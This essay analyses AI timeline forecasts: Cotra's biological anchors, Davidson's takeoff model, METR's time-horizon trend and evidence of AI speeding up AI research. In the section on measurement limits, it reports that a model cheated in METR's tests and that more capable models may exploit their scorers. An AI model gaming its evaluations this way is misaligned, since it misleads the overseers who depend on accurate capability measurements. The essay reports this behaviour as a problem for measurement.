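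| Physical computation per training run | 1.9 | 4 to 5 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 2.5 | 12 | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Davidson's original settings give totals of about 1.9 for physical computation and 2.5 for effective compute, almost the same as Cotra's. Alexander's expected figure of 2.8 for physical computation is his total of 3.6 divided by 1.3. Neither Cotra nor Davidson modelled changes in the length of training runs, which Alexander counts as a third component of physical computation.

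On Alexander's figures, algorithmic progress explains about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude, but on Crox's it explains only about half. The rest comes from developers buying and using more computation than expected.

Alexander calls Cotra and Davidson "pretty close" on spending and on the price of computation. For Cotra, this seems right up to 2025. Her inputs imply that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Alexander recalls that her forecast for that year was almost exactly right. Her assumption that spending would then double only every two years until 2040 looks weaker. But Crox expects that developers can afford the current pace only until around 2030, after which each would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for the next generation of models.

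### How Cotra arrived at 1.3

Cotra's low figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study, in which the computation needed to match the image classifier AlexNet fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

Cotra had little to compare this with. Hernandez and Brown also reported that commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, on unchanged hardware. A 2013 study had measured progress in six areas of computing, but Cotra didn't examine it in detail, partly because most of that progress predated the deep learning boom. She relied instead on Paul Christiano's impression that the study's halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months.

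Cotra then slowed the rate to about 1.3 times a year. She doubted that researchers could tune their methods to a model that didn't exist yet, and she thought halving the computation for a transformative model might require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She acknowledged that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and that some readers would adjust in the other direction.

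Alexander thinks the error arose because matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones. Transformative AI is a hard task, so he thinks the AlexNet figure was bound to be too low.

The study Cotra used already contained some evidence for this. In a comment on the retrospective, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had found halving times between 25 days and six months on other tasks. These were mostly harder tasks done with transformers.

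Another reader asked whether progress on the hard task will also slow down once researchers have made the obvious improvements. Alexander wasn't sure, but he expected diminishing returns if researchers keep trying to reach one fixed level of intelligence with less compute, and not necessarily if they keep moving on to higher levels. The rate of 3 a year is therefore less reliable as a forecast for the 2030s than as a description of recent progress.

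### What faster growth does to the date

At constant growth, the time needed to reach a requirement is

years = gap in orders of magnitude / log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and Cotra's median requirement was around 3 × 10³⁴, roughly 12 orders of magnitude more. The gap closes in 2042 at Alexander's expected growth rate of 3.6x a year and in 2032 at his observed rate of 10.7x.

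If Cotra had been right about algorithmic progress and nothing else had changed, the gap would have closed in 13 years. Correcting only physical computation gives 18 years. On these figures, Alexander is right that the correction to algorithmic progress accounts for most of the reduction. Using Hernandez and Brown's factor of 1.7 a year without slowing it down would also have given 18 years, so their estimate contributed somewhat more to her error than her own adjustment did.

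Even the slow rate gives 2042, eight years before Cotra's median. The difference comes from her assumption that growth would slow. Her inputs for 2025 to 2040 imply growth of 2.5x a year, and at that rate the gap takes 30 years to close, which gives 2050.

Faster growth also makes errors in the anchors less costly. An anchor that is wrong by three orders of magnitude moves the date by 5.4 years at a growth rate of 3.6 and by 2.9 years at 10.7. Here are the dates on which effective compute reaches each anchor's median requirement, starting from GPT-3 in 2020:

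| Anchor | Requirement (FLOP) | Date at 3.6 a year | Date at 10.7 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2039 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

The fast column assumes that developers can keep up the present rate for another decade, which Crox and the AI Futures Project both doubt. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year until 2030 and 2.5 a year after that, it would reach the medium-horizon anchor in 2033, the long-horizon anchor in 2042 and the evolution anchor in 2049. The slowdown widens the gap between the medium-horizon and evolution anchors from the table's six years to 16, so the choice of anchor matters little only while growth is fast.

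### Davidson's model and GATE

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) combines Cotra's framework with economists' models of automation, as *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains. Unlike Cotra, Davidson models how less capable AI systems speed up progress on the way to AGI.

In his model, AI first takes over a small share of tasks, weighted by economic value. It then contributes to software and hardware research and attracts more investment. These raise effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. Open Philanthropy's summary of the work specifies that AGI comes from improving and scaling up existing machine-learning methods, with no new paradigm.

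Davidson calls the distance between partial and full automation the *effective FLOP gap*. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he estimates that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer singled out this gap as the model's most important parameter. Effective compute grows 10,000-fold in ten years if it multiplies by 2.5 each year, and in about four years if it multiplies by 10.7, not counting any help from the AI systems themselves.

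The gap measures the distance between two levels of capability, so Davidson also needed an estimate of the effective compute that one of them requires. He based it on the biological anchors, as Epoch AI did for GATE, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. His central estimate for full automation was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. That is about 30 times Cotra's median, and the difference is larger after allowing for two years of better algorithms. In his model, the feedback from automation outweighed the higher requirement, and the resulting date was in the early 2040s according to Alexander and about 2040 according to Crox.

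*GATE* (2025) adds more economic detail to the same core. It includes the cost of quickly expanding the stock of chips and other capital, which slows growth even when investors are willing to pay. Users can change the requirement for full automation, the returns to research, and the limits on hardware efficiency. The AI Futures Project gives *GATE*'s date as 2034.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox enters Epoch AI's growth figures. This would be good evidence that the biological part was sound, but Crox had changed the requirement as well. He reports the effect of each change separately:

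| Version of Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

His average of 2030 comes from scenarios that include both changes. Most of these scenarios also assume slower future growth. The central scenario gives 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one 2026 and the conservative one 2035.

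Crox derived the lower requirement from existing AI systems. He judged that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated that training them had taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, in 2022 terms. Davidson had estimated that automating all tasks would take six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1% of them. Starting from 2.5% leaves a little over five orders of magnitude, which gives a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP.

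In the calculation that Alexander cites, the biological requirement delayed the forecast at least as much as slow growth did. Changing the requirement moved the date by eight years, and changing the growth rates moved it by five to six years. Crox attributes about half of the total shift to growth. He considers the growth figures uncontroversial and the lower requirement more debatable, because it depends on his guess about how much research AI could automate.

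This is stronger evidence against Davidson's figure of 10³⁶ than against Cotra's anchors. Combining Cotra's median requirement with Alexander's figure for observed growth, the simple calculation gives 2031, even without including automation. Crox's requirement also still depends partly on biology, because Davidson's estimate of the gap draws on how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

### Whether rerunning the model tests the anchors

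If forecasters keep a brain-based requirement and update only the growth rates, they get dates in the early to mid 2030s. Alexander sees this as a success for Cotra's method, because the corrected forecast falls within the current range of opinion, which he puts at the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Agreement with current opinion is a weak test, though, because the opinion could be wrong and Cotra's work helped form it. One reader of the retrospective says that working through her report and replacing some of her values moved their own median from about 2050 to about 2030. When people who learned from the framework agree with its corrected output, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

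The test is also too easy to pass. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, it reaches five of the six anchors between 2028 and 2037, all within Alexander's range, so forecasters could have chosen the genome or evolution anchor and still seemed right. The rerun shows that assuming slow growth was enough to make the 2020 forecast late, but it can't show that the medium-horizon anchor was a good estimate of the compute required.

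Another commenter doubted that correcting one input in 2020 would have changed the published date, because Cotra might have unintentionally adjusted other inputs until the date seemed reasonable again. The commenter pointed to her 2022 update, which moved her median ten years earlier through about five changes, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress. This shows that the model had other inputs she could reasonably have changed. Alexander replied that only one study of the right kind existed in 2020, so she had little freedom to choose a different rate of algorithmic progress, and that looking into the details had made him less suspicious.

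Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific problem, which Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422* because he hadn't heard it before. To base a forecast for machines on the brain, Cotra had to estimate how much less efficient 2020 machine-learning methods were than the brain. Schneider-Joseph quotes an estimate of about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one, though Cotra's main calculation uses a smaller factor, ten. She based the estimate on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a computer chip with that of the brain.

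Most of these comparisons don't depend on the state of machine learning in 2020. They would have given much the same estimate in 2000, and would again in 2040. But Cotra treated the result as the requirement for 2020, then lowered it for each later year to account for expected improvements in algorithms.

This problem gets worse as algorithmic progress gets faster. Suppose the estimate describes algorithms from twenty years before or after 2020. If algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, twenty years of progress is worth 2.3 orders of magnitude, which moves the date by about four years when effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year. If they improve by a factor of 3 a year, it is worth 9.5 orders of magnitude, which moves the date by about nine years even with effective compute growing by a factor of 10.7 a year. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress therefore makes it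 more important which year's algorithms the biological estimate describes, although it makes an ordinary error in an anchor matter less.

Alexander thought that Cotra had partly avoided the problem by also comparing AI systems with animals that have similar numbers of neurons. These comparisons depend on what AI could do in 2020, but they rely on a judgement about whether, for example, an image classifier is as impressive as a bee. In the open thread, he asked whether people who had studied the report more closely had all missed the point.

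### What counts as algorithmic progress

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a factor of 3 a year, is uncertain because researchers don't measure it directly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the usual approach, which starts from a curve relating training computation to capability. A better training method shifts this curve to the left because it reaches each level of capability with less computation.

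The result depends on which models researchers compare. A critic of one recent estimate argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drove its results. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Later models matched them with far less computation, so progress looks very rapid with these two as the baseline. The critic wanted researchers to report separate rates for the most efficient methods available and for the most capable models.

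Estimates can also be too high, because some methods help only the model they were designed for, and adding up their gains overstates long-run progress. Crox therefore used a factor of 1.5 a year in his conservative scenario. He also considered that the new reasoning models might raise the rate to a factor of 10 a year or more. With physical computation growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude would close in about 16 years at the rate of 1.5 and about eight at the rate of 10.

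Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. Schneider-Joseph told Crox that transformers do better than older network designs at today's scale but worse at small scales. If so, how much computation transformers save depends on the size of the model researchers test. Cotra's requirement is for a training run of around 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods, far larger than anyone has tried. To estimate how much algorithmic progress has reduced that requirement, forecasters have to assume that gains measured on smaller models carry over to that scale.

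Test-time compute makes the accounting even harder, because a model can improve without more training by working longer on each answer. Cotra's framework doesn't account for this separately. A forecaster can treat it as algorithmic progress, treat it as a reduction in the training compute required, or leave it out and risk underestimating capability.

Alexander notes that time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when developers introduced test-time compute. He still doubts that test-time compute was a major cause of Cotra's error, because its effect is probably small compared with the twelve orders of magnitude in the forecast. The arithmetic supports him, since at 2.5-fold growth a year, test-time compute would have to be worth about eight orders of magnitude of training compute to bring a forecast forward from 2050 to 2030.

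Test-time compute could still account for several years of the forecast's lateness. Compute takes two and a half years to grow by one order of magnitude at Cotra's rate, and there is no settled figure for how much training test-time compute can replace. Yudkowsky told Alexander that test-time compute and reinforcement learning on a model's reasoning were the kind of change he had in mind in 2021. This is less of a problem for Davidson's model, because his report covers the tradeoff between run-time and training compute.

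### Whether METR has ruled out the "seconds" anchor

Alexander also uses METR's results to judge the anchors directly. AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours. He rules out the anchor with a horizon of seconds because AGI would already be here if that were enough. He thinks a horizon of years is unlikely too, because people can divide most long projects into shorter pieces. He suspects that the average employee of an AI developer stays for less than a year, yet these companies complete long projects.

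This argument seems to rest on a confusion between METR's time horizon and Cotra's effective horizon length. We can't tell from a time horizon of five hours how long the training examples were.

METR's results may favour short training horizons. Language models do much of their learning by predicting the next word, which takes about one subjective second per example, and they now complete tasks that take people hours. Cotra suggested in 2020 that skills learned on short problems might carry over to long ones. But developers have since added reinforcement learning on longer tasks, so short examples alone may not have been enough.

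The short-horizon anchor estimates how much computation transformative AI requires, so the natural test is whether AI becomes transformative after developers reach that amount. At Alexander's observed growth rate, effective compute is a little above 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026 and reaches the anchor's median of 10³¹ in about 2028. The GPT-N anchor that Cotra added in 2022 is about one-thirtieth as large, so developers should reach it about now. If they pass both without producing transformative AI, that will count against short horizons, though they may need some years to turn affordable computation into a working system.

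So far, developers have clearly passed only the lifetime anchor, in about 2025 on this calculation. Cotra never put much weight on that anchor.

The choice between horizons matters more than Alexander suggests when he adds that it hardly matters on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders apart, a difference that takes 13 years to cover at a growth rate of 3.6x a year and seven years at 10.7x. That is most of the gap between the early and late forecasts in the current debate.

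### Early warnings about the growth inputs

Several readers identified the weak input before there was much new data, as Cotra herself had done in the report.

The blogger nostalgebraist mainly criticised the report for depending on Moore's law. If computation keeps getting cheaper, developers will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution, so the elaborate model seemed to add little to that assumption. Alexander disagrees because he thinks working out a date from the assumption is useful in itself. But nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. The blogger was warning that the number was unreliable, but did not predict that it would prove too low.

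Kokotajlo predicted the direction of the error, since he thought in 2021 that Cotra's rate of improvement was too slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also predicted it, with two more years of data than Cotra had.

Hobbhahn also explained that the model was overconfident because Cotra used wide probability distributions for the compute requirement but fixed values for important growth inputs, including the rate at which algorithms improve. Letting algorithmic progress vary between 1.3x and 3x a year, with Alexander's expected figures for everything else, would have given dates from 2033 to 2042 for meeting her median requirement. Alexander notes that with the rate fixed, the model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's median forecast.

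## Whether capability trends can be extended to transformative AI

The case for replacing the anchors depends on METR's trend being regular enough to extend, and on forecasters being able to say which time horizon would count as transformative AI. In 2025, when the best models had horizons of an hour or two, METR could measure the trend fairly well. By 2026 the best models were completing most of METR's tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

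### How fast horizons are growing

The doubling time depends on which models a forecaster includes. In its January 2026 revision, METR found that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At these rates, a horizon would grow between about 3.6-fold and 17-fold in a year.

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it considers natural because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

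Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly around four months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo now uses 4 months and Lifland 4.5, compared with the group's earlier median of 5.5. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information and gives 3.6 months for METR's November update.

Errors in the human completion times probably don't explain the trend. METR treats the average time of people's successful attempts as exact, even for tasks that few people tried. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them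 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that made every task look twice as long would double every horizon without changing the growth rate. A bias that varied with task length would affect the growth rate, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people.

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Growing from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than growing from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

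Leading models crossed that flat stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may therefore come from the tasks, but not all of it can, because growth stayed fast afterwards. From February to November 2025, METR's estimates rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling about every four months.

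Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines several dozen benchmarks into one score, has grown more steadily. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says scores have risen 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's own index and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the time horizon doubles every 130 days at 14 points a year and every 111 days at 16.4. These rates agree with METR's chart partly because the rule comes from models that METR had measured. Still, the index covers many more kinds of test, and its growth hasn't slowed.

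A forecaster can't date transformative AI from the index alone, because its points have no meaning outside it. They could extend the line to 200 points and still not know what an AI with that score could do.

### Where the measurements run out

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. It added the warning in May 2026, along with its result for Claude Mythos Preview.

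To locate the point where its fitted curve crosses 50%, METR needs some long tasks that the AI mostly fails as well as shorter ones that it mostly completes. Once the AI completes most of the longest tasks, the crossing point lies beyond the data, and its position depends on the shape of the curve. Rearranging the formula for that curve gives

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose an AI completes 70% of tasks that take people 16 hours. Its horizon is 37 hours if β is 1 and 87 hours if β is 0.5. If it completes 80% of those tasks instead, its horizon at a β of 0.5 rises from 87 to 256 hours. The suite has so few long tasks that two or three more successes can produce a jump of that size.

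In March 2026, Cotra discussed METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes over 14 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. The test suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and the model completed 14 of them at least some of the time, leaving only five to distinguish it from a much better model.

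The evidence for how long people take on long tasks is also weak. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and used estimates for the rest. Measuring gets harder as horizons grow, since timing a month-long task would mean paying several professionals to spend a month each on it.

Cheating makes the results even less certain. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. Adding longer tasks may not solve this, because a more capable model may also be better at exploiting the program that scores it.

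METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR has therefore been able to follow the trend past its old ceiling, though the times for the new tasks are estimates and a working week is still only a fiftieth of a working year.

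### Which horizon would be enough

No benchmark shows what time horizon amounts to transformative AI, so forecasters have to choose one. The table shows how long it would take to get from a horizon of 16 hours, which METR's measurements reached in early 2026, to each of four possible targets. It assumes plain exponential growth and working years of 2,000 hours.

| Target horizon | Doublings | Years at 89 days each | Years at 4 months each | Years at 196 days each |
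|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| One year | 7.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Three years | 8.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 125 years | 13.9 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 7.5 |

For a target time horizon of one year, the choice between METR's doubling times changes the date by two years. Raising the target from one month to 125 years adds between two and a half and nearly six years, depending on the doubling time. Every combination gives a date before the middle of 2034.

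In early 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The AI Futures Project considers the automated coder milestone reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Nobody had measured how this milestone relates to a one-year or a three-year horizon.

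The change had a limited effect on his forecast, because a factor of three is 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his doubling time. His median for an automated coder moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so faster measured growth and the other revisions must account for most of the shift. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Cotra doubts that long time horizons mean much. If several people shared the work of fixing one failing test, they would get in each other's way, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and companies almost always split projects that take years of work. She suspects that many long software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. In that case, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing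 and others doing the individual tasks. An 80-hour horizon is 2.3 doublings from 16 hours, or nine months at the recent rate.

She expects this to work only partly. People on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing six months of work so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. A colleague of hers at METR proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would take, since that time stops growing once people can share the work. If he is right, horizons measured by one person's time should start growing faster than exponentially at about the lengths AI reached in 2026. Lifland expects something similar, but his argument is that longer projects need few new skills.

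An automated coder would also still fall short of transformative AI, and a horizon measured on software can't show by how much.

### How much the horizon depends on the work

An AI's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 and a half hours for 50% success, since corrected to about 12, and roughly one hour for 80%. That gap is nearly four doublings, so at the recent rate, AIs would succeed on 80% of tasks of a given length about 15 months after they first succeed on half. METR has found similar trends at both levels, which suggests that a stricter standard delays when AIs reach a given horizon but doesn't change how fast horizons grow. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

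How easily the AI can check its own work matters even more. In early 2026 Ryan Greenblatt tried current models on very large software projects that needed no new ideas and whose results could be checked easily and with few resources. On two projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of work, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work with little help. He put the 50% horizon on tasks of this kind somewhere between a month and several years, which is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, though he had expected it to be only about four times as long.

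Greenblatt's explanation in Redwood Research is that the AI can write a set of tests and then keep changing its program until they pass. It makes bad decisions, but the tests expose most of them and it can try again. Easy checking also helps during training, because developers can automatically reward the model for correct work. When he gave the same system the research problem of improving something experts had already optimised, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It was poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue.

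He thinks time horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Horizons on easily checked tasks would then be 40 to 60 times longer than on those internal tasks, a difference of almost six doublings. A forecaster who uses the wrong kind of task could be off by nearly two years even with the right doubling time and target.

Greenblatt still raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. Little of that research is easy to check, but he thought very strong performance on the easily checked part could speed up the rest. He also took the easily checked tasks as a real example of time horizons growing faster than exponentially. But he thinks models have poor judgement in many fields, and that their judgement is improving considerably more slowly than their ability to carry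 out tasks.

METR tested some of that judgement in its November update. It asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Erdil thought the brain was a better guide than extrapolation where every attempt fails like this.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents succeed at real research tasks inside the company. On tasks that take people two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. So in October, when AI had a week-long horizon on METR's tests, OpenAI's agents by this estimate still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff gave them. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring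 training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Fitting METR's curve to those four percentages, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling roughly every five months, not much slower than on METR's own tasks. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% estimate is less reliable because it is for tasks much shorter than any used in the fit.

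Naam uses the 80% horizon to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He puts this horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for impossible requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes for Google. Extrapolating from the Capabilities Index and METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He says the gap has been growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

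Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. An employee who already knows the code can be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR would call ten hours long might take someone at OpenAI one hour. OpenAI also warns that its employees may have changed what they ask for as the agents improved. If employees moved on to harder requests, the success rate would understate progress.

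Naam's evidence is a good reason not to assume that a time horizon on METR's suite describes what AI can do in a workplace. It is weaker evidence that progress is slow, because success rates on longer tasks rose quickly. But a company deciding whether it could manage without human engineers would care a lot about the 80% figure, and in these data the 50% and 80% figures have not risen together as they do on METR's tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to fields such as self-driving and computer use, but its data are less robust, so it can't show how reliable AI will be in ordinary work.

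### Computation, research effort and automation

Time horizons have grown while developers were rapidly adding computation and researchers. By Scott Alexander's figures, effective compute has been growing 10.7-fold a year. If horizons double three times a year, each doubling takes about a 2.2-fold increase in effective compute. If effective compute instead grew 2.5-fold a year, as Cotra assumed in 2020, each doubling would take more than ten months, and the seven doublings from 16 hours to a working year would take six years instead of 2.3.

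The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its size. Greenblatt expects growth in computation to start slowing within about three years, as chip production reaches its limits or investment becomes too large to keep rising, and he sees early signs in the supply of memory chips. If growth in effective compute dropped to the slower rate in early 2029, models would already have reached a one-year horizon at the recent pace, but the 125-year horizon would take a little over seven years from early 2026 instead of 4.6. A chip shortage would therefore delay demanding targets more than modest ones.

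The sources of progress have also changed during the period the trend covers. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The blogger TheZvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on.

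If TheZvi is right, horizons kept doubling while one major source of progress was nearly flat, so the trend doesn't depend on any single method. But developers could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute only while reinforcement learning used a small share of it. A forecaster who extends the trend for many years must assume that developers will keep finding new sources of progress as old ones run out.

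Automated research could make the trend steeper. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, with access to internal data and unreleased models. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain.

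Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling of overall progress would require:

1. If algorithms speed up and training computation doesn't, algorithms have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Researchers need computation for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive, the square of the first figure.
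3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. She guesses that it is now about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that AI speeds them up about 12 times. METR treats those polls as very weak evidence, so their similarity to Cotra's tenfold estimate adds little support for it. Cotra also argues that better AI will speed up researchers further, and that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

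If the pace doubled for good, the seven doublings needed to reach a working year would take 14 months instead of 28, but there are reasons to doubt that forecasters should assume this yet. Anthropic's index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR acknowledges that the earlier growth rate may have been unusually low. Naam adds that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors for part of the period, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the gain. On OpenAI's version of the index, growth since August 2025 has been only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's rate since late 2024.

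Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Acceleration is less apparent from public models. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the acceleration is real but grants that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

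### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Six years after the Bio Anchors report, Cotra was working at METR and forecasting near-term progress by extending measured trends. Her forecasts for 2026 looked too conservative within weeks. On 14 January, she published a forecast in Planned Obsolescence for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She set the median a few hours above the long-run trend in case the faster recent pace was real.

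By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* she guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if METR could measure it. The figure reported in November for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours, falls between her two forecasts. It is 0.7 doublings above her January median, an error of about three months at the recent rate, and 1.3 doublings below her March guess. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so neither comparison is exact. She seems to have erred in January mainly by trusting the seven-year trend over the two-year one, and then to have overcorrected in March after one surprising model.

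Her January forecast for the Capabilities Index looks better. The top score was 154 at the time, and she predicted 169 by the end of the year. Growth of 14 to 16 points a year would bring the score to between 168 and 170.

Her record doesn't show that trend forecasts are always too cautious. In her forecasts for the previous year, 2025, she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark but underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which she expected to reach $17 billion and which reached about $30 billion.

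Her forecast for the most important event, the full automation of AI research, moved much less. In January she gave it a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed high, but by March she thought it was about right again. She still thought full automation unlikely that year, because AI systems seemed worse than people at research judgement and creativity, but she no longer saw a solid trend that would rule it out. METR's chart had helped her correct a forecast about task length, but it doesn't measure those research skills, so her probability of automation still depended on her own judgement of them.

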